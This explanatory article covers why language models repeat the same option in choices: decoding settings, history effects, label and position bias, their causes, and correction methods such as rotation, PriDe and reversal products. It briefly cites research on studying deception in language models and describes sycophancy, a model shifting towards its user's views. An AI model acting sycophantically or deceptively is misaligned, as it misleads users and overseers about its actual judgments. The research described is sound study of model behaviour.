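# Order and position effects in language-model choices: why a model keeps picking the same option

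## What repeated identical choices are and how they can arise

Order and position effects are changes in a language model's choices that come from the arrangement of the options, or from the model's earlier choices, whatever the options say. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, over and over, what comes next. Developers now use such models to choose as well as to write: which way a story goes, which tool an automated assistant uses next, whether the next essay in a pile passes. A selection from offered options that decides how an interaction goes on is a *continuation choice*. When consecutive continuation choices all fall on the same option, they form a *uniform run*. ("Uniform" here means all the same. A uniform distribution, which spreads the picks evenly, is close to the opposite.)

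Take an invented example. In an interactive story a traveller is crossing a forest, and every turn offers the same three ways on:

- A. Follow the river
- B. Take the ridge
- C. Cut through the trees

A model chooses repeatedly from a menu of three options. Each makes for a decent story, and none earns more than the others, yet the model picks A twelve times in a row. If every pick were an even three-way draw, that would happen once in 531,441 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. The cause could be the letter A, the option's place at the top of the menu, the river in the option, the A's already in the transcript, or a software setting that has little to do with any of these. Any of them could produce the same twelve A's, so the run alone doesn't identify the cause.

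### How a model makes a single pick

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain how a model generates each token. The model takes in all the text so far and gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In their toy example, a customer-support system has four possible next steps with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A separate procedure, the decoder, then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

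A model can pick from a menu with a single token. In an example from *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, a developer asks for the Latin for "ant", offers three lettered answers and limits the reply to one token. Claude replies "C". In the forest story, the tokens that matter are also A, B and C.

*Log-odds* are often easier to work with than probabilities. The log-odds of A against B are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. An even split gives 0, a 51–49 split gives 0.04, and a 99–1 split gives 4.6. At the standard setting, the log-odds equal A's score minus B's. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, could therefore read the strength of a preference directly from models whose internals are open to inspection, instead of inferring it from many repeated choices, as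 economists must with people.

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, which also divides the log-odds by the temperature. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the leading step has a 64% chance at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring token. *Greedy decoding* gives the same result as this limit because it always takes the top-scoring token, without drawing random numbers.

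### How a 51% preference becomes a perfect run

Suppose the story can continue in only two ways, A and B, and that at temperature 1 the model gives A a probability of 51% and B 49% at every turn. The rows below all use the same scores and differ only in the decoder's setting.

| Setting | Chance of A on one turn | Chance of twelve A's in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 51% | about 1 in 3,200 |
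| Temperature 0.1 | 60% | about 1 in 470 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 98% | about 4 in 5 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | certain |

Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, however small its lead. With three options, 34% against 33% and 33% is enough. Hydari and Iqbal note that when several tokens tie for the top score, the usual implementation takes the one with the lowest index in the vocabulary, so a model with no preference between A and B could still produce A twelve times.

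Twelve identical greedy picks should therefore not be counted as twelve independent choices. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms (2026)*, a paper on how to study deception in language models, makes the general point that deterministic selection only applies a fixed rule to the model's scores and adds no act of choice inside the model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models (2026)* gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.45 at each step. Sampling would produce that word ten times in a row in about one of every 2,900 attempts, while greedy decoding produces it every time and so over-represents it.

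Greedy decoding is not always available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests, and Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only value the earlier Fable 5 accepts. At temperature 1, a model needs a much stronger preference than under greedy decoding to pick the same option every time. If the chance of A is the same at every turn, it must be at least about 94% for twelve in a row to be more likely than not. These models also reason in text before they answer, so the relevant figure is how often the whole process, reasoning included, ends in A.

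### Label, position and content

In the forest menu, the river is both option A and the top line, so a model that prefers A could be favouring the letter, the position or the river itself. *Label bias* is a preference for an option's identifier, whatever the option says. *Position bias* is a preference for a place in the list, whatever option appears there. *Content preference* is a preference for what the option says, and it persists when the options are reordered or relabelled.

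Twelve more turns of the same menu would not separate them. One rearranged menu can, provided that it sends the three to different lines:

| Line | Label | Text | A pick here points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | Cut through the trees | position bias |
| Second | A | Take the ridge | label bias |
| Third | C | Follow the river | content preference |

The more obvious rearrangement, moving the texts while leaving the letters in alphabetical order, is a weaker test. If the model still answers A, we can rule out a preference for the river, but A is still on top, so we can't tell whether the model is favoring the letter or the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with exam questions in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They addressed it by scrambling the letters and, separately, by removing them.

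Scrambling the letters may itself affect the answer, because a list that runs B, A, C looks odd. When Zheng and colleagues scrambled the letters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. A model can also have all three preferences at once, and a single pick then shows only which was strongest on that menu. If the decoder samples, the rearranged menu has to be run many times to give a reliable result.

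In most real stories the option texts change from turn to turn. If a model picks A from twelve different menus in a row, it is less likely to be choosing by content, unless the menu writer has a habit such as always putting the bold move first.

### Three routes to a uniform run

In the simplest case, a model repeats a choice because some preference, of whatever kind, leads it to the same option at each turn. Its earlier picks don't cause the later ones, so it would keep choosing option A even if the transcript were erased after every pick.

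Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, sending each question in a separate session so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. On some menus, options A and B were the same portfolio, with the same return and risk. Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, still put on average about 99.95% of its A-or-B probability on one of the two. If that preference stayed constant, sampling at temperature 1 would give twelve identical picks in a row more than 99% of the time, even with no earlier answers in the context. The average for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was about 58%, and sampling with a constant preference of that size would give twelve in a row roughly once in 660 attempts.

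On the second route, the earlier picks themselves make the next one more likely. This does require memory, which for a language model mostly means text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the interface to its models keeps nothing between requests by default, so the developer sends the full conversation each time, including the model's previous responses, marked as the assistant's. The conversation and the new response must all fit in the *context window*, the text that a model can refer to while it generates a response. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the limit at up to a million tokens on current models, and the forest story would fill a tiny part of that. When the model makes its twelfth pick, the eleven earlier A's are part of the input from which it computes the scores.

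The model might also have decided privately, at turn one, to stick with A, but its repeated choices do not establish this. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* discusses a similar case, in which a user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. That answer does not establish that the model had settled on 7 earlier, since it can arise when the question is asked. Likewise, a model that keeps choosing to follow the river may not have resolved to do so at the start. Models that reason before answering, however, may have written such a resolution down. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default, while many older ones drop it, so the same transcript of A's can be produced with or without that reasoning in the context.

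The effect of a model's past answers on its later ones is well documented in tasks other than choosing from a menu. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asks for code using one data-plotting method and later asks for a different method. With its earlier answer in the context, the model carried over a distance measure that belonged to the first method, which introduced a bug. Without that answer, it wrote correct code. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that placed either "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn, kept every other token the same, and measured how much the log-odds of the next answer changed. The first answer shifted the second even though the two questions were different (for example, whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically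 demanding) and the conversation contained no request for consistency.

Such a change in probability is called a *history effect*. It can be modest at each step and still produce long runs. In the example of three options with an even chance at the start, suppose that each earlier A adds 0.5 (an invented figure) to the log-odds of A against the other two together. The chance of A then rises from 33% on the first turn to 45% after one A, 69% after three and 86% after five. If the same rule holds for B and C, a run of twelve on some option happens about one time in ten, compared with one in 177,147 without the history effect. The first pick in such a run is due to chance, and a fresh start could just as well have ended in twelve C's. History effects can also make a model switch options after seeing its past picks.

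Feedback opens the third route. Change the story so that the traveller finds food by the river, and finds it again the next time. Now the transcript holds a reason to stay as well as a habit of staying. Psychologists have long had to pull these two apart in people and animals, who repeat their choices more than the rewards alone would predict. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, use a model of a simple learner in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are

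β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B).

Each Q is a running estimate of an option's reward. Each C tracks how often the learner has recently chosen that option, regardless of reward. After every choice, the chosen option's C moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the other option's C shrinks by the same fraction. The weight β sets how much Q counts, and φ sets how much C counts. If φ is zero, only rewards can sustain a run, which is the third route. If β is zero and φ is positive, the learner repeats itself out of habit alone, which is the second route. The equation describes simulated learners and was not fitted to language models, but the distinction between reward and habit applies to them too.

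The reward term in the same model can also be biased. The learner may update its estimates more after outcomes that are better than expected than after ones that are worse. In that case, a lucky early reward keeps it choosing the same option for longer than the full record would justify.

These causes can also combine. A slight bias towards the first option listed can decide the first pick, the growing run of A's can strengthen that bias, and an attractive detail in the option, such as food by the river, can be enough to make the model pick it again. Experiments that change or hide the earlier picks can show how much each cause contributed, which a finished transcript can't.

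### Whose picks are in the context

If a human player chooses the path instead and the model only narrates, the twelve A's come from the player. If the player makes the first eleven choices and leaves the twelfth to the model, the model may pick A again to match the taste the player has shown. In a story, that may serve the player well. It is also closer to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to shift towards its user's views, which Armstrong separates from the pull of the model's own answers because the pressure has a different source.

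Developers often put a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, and the answers in those examples can shift the model's preferences even though nobody has chosen anything during the interaction. Zheng and colleagues found that one early model, LLaMA-30B, avoided the letter C when the prompt had no examples and favoured it when the prompt had five.

Whether a pick counts as the model's own depends partly on formatting. Anthropic notes that developers can write earlier assistant turns, so those turns need not have come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore give a model eleven A's that it never chose, which is known as a *forced history*. In that case, "the model's own picks" means the picks in the assistant's turns.

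### When the same answer is the right answer

If a model is asked twelve times for the Latin for "ant", with the same lettered answers each time and the correct one at C, it should choose C every time. Buchanan and Foster also included menus with a clearly better option, in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. After they combined each menu with its mirror image to cancel out the effect of position, all twelve models favoured the better portfolio every time. One of these models was Qwen3 14B, so a model can choose almost entirely by position when the options are identical and still choose reliably when one is plainly better.

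When the options are equally good, no single pick in the run is an error. But the repetition makes the forest story less varied, which may matter a good deal to a reader but not to a program that only requires the traveller to reach the other side.

Repeating choices out of habit can sometimes be an advantage. Hoxha and colleagues simulated the evolution of populations of 1,000 learners over 200 generations, with the most successful learners leaving more descendants. A tendency to repeat choices regardless of outcome usually evolved when one option was rewarded 95% of the time and the other 5%, and learners had 80 trials with the same pair. When the odds were 55% and 45%, or learners had only five trials per pair, a tendency to alternate evolved instead. Both tendencies evolved less consistently than the bias towards good surprises, which emerged in nearly all the stable environments.

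## How an option's label and position affect a single choice

The first pick in the forest story comes before any others, so earlier picks can't influence it. If something other than the content biases the model towards A, it must be the option's letter or its position in the menu. On English exam questions, this bias is much weaker in the large models of 2026 than in those of 2023. It can still decide a choice between options of similar merit, such as the three paths through the forest.

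### How a model gets from an option to a letter

To answer a lettered question, a model has to choose an option and produce its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence that two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, choose the option first. They used school science questions and a trivial task in which the prompt calls an object white and then asks for its colour. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the model's answer from the numbers inside the network. Once the model had read the last option, a probe could identify the line containing the option it would choose. A probe could identify the letter only later, just before the reply. When the researchers shuffled the letters and left the texts in place, the early probe still identified the right line but not the letter, while the late probe still identified the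 letter but not the line.

Bias could enter at either step. A preference for the top line would most naturally act while the model compares the options, and a preference for the letter A when it turns the winner into a letter. This is a guess, because Wong and colleagues studied how models reach an answer and didn't trace biases to either step. But the second step can go wrong by itself. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), an earlier study of the same mechanism, lists label bias as one reason a model may fail to attach the right letter to its answer, so a model could favour the ridge and still reply "A".

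PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues for correcting the bias, assumes that bias and content add in log-odds. The probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior probability for that letter multiplied by the probability it gives the text beside it. Under this assumption, the same bias has more effect when the options are close on content. Suppose there are two options and the top one, A, gets a bonus of 1. If the model favours the river by 3 on content, it picks the river 98% of the time when the river is on top and 88% of the time when it isn't. If it favours the river by only 0.2, the figures are 77% and 31%. Under greedy decoding, reordering the menu would always change the choice in the second case but never in the first.

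### Letter or line?

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on three sets of exam-style questions. In their simplest test, they moved the correct answer to the same letter in every question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest when the correct answer was always C (74.2%) and lowest when it was always D (60.9%).

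The versions with scrambled letters and with no letters separated the effect of the letter from that of the position, which that test couldn't do. For each letter, the researchers computed the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer carried that letter, then took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. Without letters, they did the same for each line. An unbiased model would score close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5.5 points on the normal menus and 5.1 with scrambled letters. Scrambling lets any letter appear on any line, so the remaining bias had to come mostly from the letters. Removing the letters lowered the score to 1.0, so most of this model's bias was label bias.

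LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, however, kept a pronounced bias even without letters. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, the bias on MMLU grew slightly, which suggests that their label and position biases had been partly cancelling out. Some of these results may be due to the method. To get an answer from an open model without letters, the researchers compared the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length, which is a different task from naming a letter.

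Letters also seem to reduce a bias towards the first position when newer models write questions instead of answering them. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend to place the correct answer at B, and Gemini models at B or C. When the researchers told the models to leave out the letters, the correct answer moved towards the first position across the models.

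Survey questions have no correct answer that could outweigh a model's preference for a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire, to 43 models. They defined *A-bias* as the probability that a model picks "A" when the answers appear in random order, minus the probability if all letters were equally likely. On a two-option question, an A-bias of 0.3 means that the model picks "A" 80% of the time across random answer orders.

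All the models showed substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer came close to giving the same answer every time. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.) The bias persisted when the researchers also randomised where "A" stood in the list, so at least part of it was a preference for the letter. Once they averaged over all the orders, the models without instruction training spread their answers almost evenly, as if the content hardly mattered. Models with instruction training varied more from question to question. The bias could seriously distort the results, since reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men.

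### Exam questions in 2026

In the broadest recent test, published in October 2026 as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on MMLU four times at temperature 0. The correct answer was always at A in the first run, then always at B, at C and at D in the other three, which made about 56,000 test items per model and prompt. They reported the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst letter. The table gives this gap, in percentage points, for six of the models with extended reasoning switched off.

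| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step by step | Step by step after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The same calculation on the 2023 figures gives a gap of 27.0 points for LLaMA-30B and 13.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.2 with the comparable prompt. The 56.9-point gap is the drop in the smallest model's accuracy when the correct answer moved from A to B after five solved examples. That model has 1.7 billion parameters, but the same examples raised the gap of DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, from 1.6 to 10.1. Part of what looks like a model's own bias can therefore come from the prompt.

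Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but their results support this mainly among the smaller models. Averaged over the four prompts, the gap falls from 20.7 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 5.4 at 8 billion, with no steady trend above that size. Qwen3-32B averages 3.8 points, slightly better than GPT-5.2 at 4.4 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 at 4.6.

Step-by-step reasoning helped more reliably, though not for every model. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the gap for all the Qwen models and took DeepSeek-V4 from 8.1 to 1.5. It made no difference to GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose slightly. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found that the same instruction had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Li and colleagues also switched on the thinking modes of the two DeepSeek models, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before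 it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 then became less biased, while DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove. Li and colleagues call thinking models nearly immune to position bias, but for lettered questions their evidence comes from two models by one developer.

Gaps were larger outside English, even with the step-by-step instruction. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, Qwen3-32B had 29.5 in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B, a close relative, had 27.5 in Japanese. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. With 1,425 questions per language, a gap of two or three points may be noise, but the gaps above 20 points are far too big for that. GPT-5.2's gap in Japanese was only 6.0 points. Its much larger gap in Chinese is hard to explain by weaker knowledge of the language, which might increase bias by making a model less sure of the content.

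The letters in this study always ran in alphabetical order, so it can't say whether label bias or position bias has shrunk.

### Choices without a right answer

On an exam question, a strong model usually favors one answer strongly because of its content, so a small gap could mean either that the bias is gone or that the content outweighs it. Telling these apart requires a test in which the options' content gives the model no reason to prefer one over another.

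In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino gave five models 7,609 Italian questions, each with two answers to choose from, and presented the answers in both orders. The prompt first included the passage that contained the answer. They then removed the passage, and finally replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. Each cell below shows how often a model picked the correct answer when it came first and when it came second. The last column shows this for one of the two irrelevant answers.

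| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% / 85% | 66% / 29% | 65% / 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% / 91% | 70% / 66% | 41% / 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% / 91% | 77% / 61% | 62% / 26% |
| Gemini 2 | 93% / 91% | 69% / 76% | 26% / 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% / 91% | 64% / 76% | 71% / 29% |

When the models could see the passage, the order of the answers hardly affected four of the five. When both answers were irrelevant, it affected all five. (The pairs in the last column often add up to less than 100% because many replies there didn't follow the required format.) Labruna and colleagues say that the bias grows exponentially with uncertainty. It clearly grows, but three stages are too few to establish that the growth is exponential. The bias can also change direction. Phi-4 favoured the second answer without the passage and the first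 when both answers were irrelevant.

The same thing happens within a single family of models. Qwen3 8B and 32B show gaps of 6.6 and 7.8 points on exam questions that they answer directly. Qwen3 14B put almost all its probability on one letter when Buchanan and Foster gave it a choice between two identical portfolios. Modest bias on questions with a right answer therefore doesn't guarantee modest bias on questions without one. None of these tests gave a thinking model a true toss-up, where reasoning may provide no basis for choosing.

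There is less evidence on larger recent models, but it is more reassuring. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recommend a course of action in invented nuclear crises. Each crisis had five options and no official right answer. The researchers ran every prompt five times at temperature 1 and reshuffled the options each time. All five recommendations agreed on 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that always picked the same position would agree with itself on only about one prompt in 625, so these models were responding to content much of the time. On the other 57%, the recommendations could have differed because of the option order, random sampling or both.

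In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, models choose between two persuaders who appear in random order. Twelve of the 15 models picked the first persuader between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. Labruna and colleagues had found a much stronger position effect on a similar task, which used pairs of arguments from a Reddit debating forum. All five of their models favoured the second argument, and Phi-4 identified the more persuasive one 82% of the time when it came second and 18% when it came first.

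A model that picks the first option about 50% of the time overall can still be affected by order. Some models lean towards the first option on some menus and the second on others, and these leanings can cancel out in the overall share.

### Good options, poor options and the middle of three

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés for four professions and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the résumés and colours into four quality tiers and compared options only within a tier. The models favoured the first option when the options were good and the second when they were poor, but the tier at which they switched differed by model. For colours, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first option only in the top tier, GPT-4o-mini in the top two and Llama 3 8B in the top three.

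The researchers deliberately paired colours so that neither consistently won. At temperature 0, all three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. This rate applies to near-ties and would be far too high as an estimate for menus in general.

Some models tended to pick the middle option when given three. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in the second-lowest tier, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time in the lowest tier. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the middle résumé in three of the four tiers. But in one tier of colours, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle and split its picks evenly between the first and last. If current models behaved the same way on the forest menu, they would tend to pick the top path when all three were attractive, and the middle or bottom path when all three were grim. This is only a hypothesis, because the three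 models tested date from 2024.

The reversal also complicates the sum in log-odds. A fixed bonus for the first position can't turn into a penalty when the options get worse, so the bonus has to depend on the options' content, at least for these models.

When a model follows position on a close call, it may have no preference between the options, or position may be overriding a real one. Yin and colleagues call the first case tie-breaking and the second distortion. In their illustration of distortion, option *a* is worth 5.0 to the model, option *b* is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the first option, so it looks indifferent between *a* and *b*. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction is added to the first option's value, the model picks *b* 87.5% of the time when *b* comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Averaged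 over both orders, it picks *b* 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference that the bonus had hidden.

The researchers ran the real comparisons again at temperature 1 to look for such hidden preferences. Of the twelve combinations of model and colour tier, eight showed a significant preference for one of the two colours. In one résumé comparison, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other. So at temperature 0, position not only settled ties but also made the models choose an option they otherwise preferred less.

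Position also outweighed gender in GPT-4o-mini's choices. The model picked the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time when comparing a man with a woman, and 93.6% when both had the same gender. Where position mattered less, a model could still have a content preference unrelated to merit. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, preferred "Christopher Taylor" to "Andrew Harris" in 64% of their direct comparisons, whichever résumé each name was attached to.

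### Where the bias comes from

The best-developed explanation concerns *attention*, which a language model uses to mix information between tokens. At each layer, every token's internal representation becomes a weighted blend of token representations. A *causal mask* restricts the blend to the token itself and the ones before it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this restriction alone favours the start of the text.

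A toy case with three tokens shows why. Each token gives equal weight to itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the third token's representation draws equally on all three tokens. The second layer averages the three representations, but the first token already makes up half of the second token's representation and a third of the third token's, so its share of the third token's representation rises to 61%. After another layer, that share is 79%, and the third token's own share has dropped to 4%. Wu and colleagues showed that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text.

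Position encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence, can favour later tokens instead, because common versions reduce attention to distant tokens. In one version, the attention weight shrinks by a factor of *e*^*m* with each token of distance, where *m* sets the strength of the decay. After *t* layers, the most influential tokens are then roughly *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) places back. With *m* = 1, that is about 6 places for ten layers and 12 for twenty. The balance therefore shifts towards the beginning with more layers and towards the end with stronger decay.

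The theorems cover simplified networks that consist only of attention. Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to look up an item's label in a list of eight. Even when the training data favoured no position, the networks were more accurate on early items, and this advantage grew with more layers. When the data favoured the first and last items, networks with position encoding did well at both ends of the list and badly in the middle. The MIT News article about this work, *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, reports the discovery of the "root cause", but also says that training data contribute.

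Both causes are well established in small networks that look things up, but there are reasons to doubt that they explain why a deployed model picks option A from a menu. Yin and colleagues explicitly distinguish the bias they study from bias in choosing between options. A general bias towards early text can't by itself explain why the same model tends to pick the first of two good colours but the second of two poor ones, or why it tends to pick the middle of three. Position also affects the same models differently when they look up information and when they choose an option. When Li and colleagues hid the answer in one of 20 documents, most models did best with that document at the beginning or the end. On lettered questions, they generally did best when the answer came first.

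Training data are a plausible cause of these effects in menus too, but the evidence is indirect. If the cause were just too many C's in the exam papers in the data, models trained on the same data should favour the same letter. Zheng and colleagues found no such pattern within the LLaMA family, and suspect that data, model size and training settings interact. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models prefer the second of two arguments because, in online debates, the stronger argument often comes later as a rebuttal. Yin and colleagues propose that a model judges options against a standard learned in training, and so rates the first option too high if it is above the standard and too low if it is below. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the preference for middle options. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

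Bias could also come from *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models with the correct answer in each position and found position bias in all five. The four newer models favoured the first option over the last, while the older one, based on a network called DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last.

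The size of the bias depended heavily on the subject. The researchers also ran a version that put the options in an ordinary sentence without letters, so the bias there had to come from position. In this version, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest reward models, was 24.3 points more accurate on school mathematics when the correct answer came first than when it came last. On MMLU, the difference was 1.8 points.

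A language model trained against such a scorer could learn to favour the top of a list. Fein and colleagues raise this possibility but don't examine whether it happens, and they note that other parts of training may matter as much.

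## Measuring and correcting order effects in a single choice

The standard way to check whether a model's choice depends on the options' content is to ask the question once per *rotation* of the options. With four options, the first query uses the original order, and each later query moves the bottom option to the top. After four queries, each option has appeared once beside each letter. Trying every possible order would take 24 queries. The letters stay in alphabetical order, so rotations measure label bias and position bias together.

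Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A in all four rotations, so its answer changed from heat to electrical to solar to light.

### Flip rate and positional skew

A question *flips* if the model chooses different content in at least two rotations, as it did with the radiator. The *flip rate* is the share of questions that flip. The *positional skew* measures how unevenly the answers to flipping questions are spread across the letters. It is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of those answers. With four options, it ranges from 0, when each letter gets 25% of the answers, to 0.43, when one letter gets them all. Both measures work on questions that have no correct answer.

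A common way to score bias is to calculate each letter's share of all the model's answers and take the standard deviation of those shares. Ok and colleagues proved that this standard deviation equals the flip rate times the positional skew if every option appears equally often beside every letter.

The proof is short. Take questions with K options. If a question doesn't flip, the model follows the same content from letter to letter, so its answers land once on each letter and every letter gets a share of 1/K. Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. The share of all answers on that letter is then

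f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

So each letter's distance from an even share is F times its distance among the flipping questions alone. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, which gives

spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew.

Two hypothetical models show why the factors are worth separating. Each answers ten four-option questions in all four rotations, giving 40 answers per model.

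| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 8 | 2 |
| Their answers on A, B, C, D | 14, 6, 6, 6 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Stable questions' answers on A, B, C, D | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 16, 8, 8, 8 |
| Flip rate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Positional skew | 0.108 | 0.433 |
| Spread (flip rate × skew) | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Both models answer A 40% of the time. Model Y chooses by content on eight questions and always answers A on the other two. Model X leans only mildly towards A, but its choice depends on the order of the options in eight questions out of ten, so a single query is a poor guide to what it prefers.

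Four random orders per question take as many runs as four rotations but don't balance the letters, so the spread typically differs from the product by about a sixth. Rotations, however, miss some flips. For the models that Ok and colleagues tested on all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 38% with rotations and 47% with the full set.

Their main study tested 41 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions. More accurate models flipped much less (a rank correlation of −0.95), but skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33). Flips were concentrated on close calls. When a question that flipped was compared with one that stayed stable, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. The skew followed each model's general preference among letters.

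### Dividing out the letter preference

PriDe estimates a model's general preference for an option label, such as A, and removes it. Suppose a model chooses between the river and the ridge. It gives A a probability of 80% when A is the river and 60% when A is the ridge, so it picks A both times.

The letter preference comes from multiplying each letter's two probabilities and taking the square root, which gives √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69 for A and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28 for B. Each path has appeared with each letter, so content affects both figures equally and cancels out when they are rescaled to add up to 1. The result is a prior of 71% for A and 29% for B. Dividing each original probability by its letter's prior and rescaling again gives the river 62% in both orders, so it is the corrected choice both times.

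Doing this for every question would require running every rotation of each one. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate the prior on about 5% of the questions, average the results, and divide that average out of the rest, which the model answers only once. With four options, this adds about 15% to the number of queries. The method assumes that one average prior suits every question. The résumé and paint-colour experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this, because the favoured position changed with the quality of the options.

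### Combining answers from several orders

The *reversal product* method runs each question twice, once with the options in a given order and once in reverse. It then multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. In the example above, the river gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the ridge gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the method picks the river.

With four options, reversing the order swaps A with D and B with C. Multiplying an option's probabilities from the two orders adds its log scores, so each option gets the bonuses for both of its letters. If the bonuses for A to D are 3, 1, −1 and −3, they cancel for every option. If A has a bonus of 2 and the other letters have none, the options shown at A and D each get 2 and the other two options get nothing, so some of the bias remains. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding letter preferences of known shape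 to models' scores. On average, about half of a model's own letter preference was of the kind that reversal doesn't cancel.

A majority vote takes the option chosen most often over a set of orders. On the radiator question, a vote over the four rotations would be a four-way tie, but averaging the probabilities would give the right answer, heat. Heat still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability when it was at B, C and D. Nearly all the rest went to whichever option was at A, so each rival did well in only one rotation.

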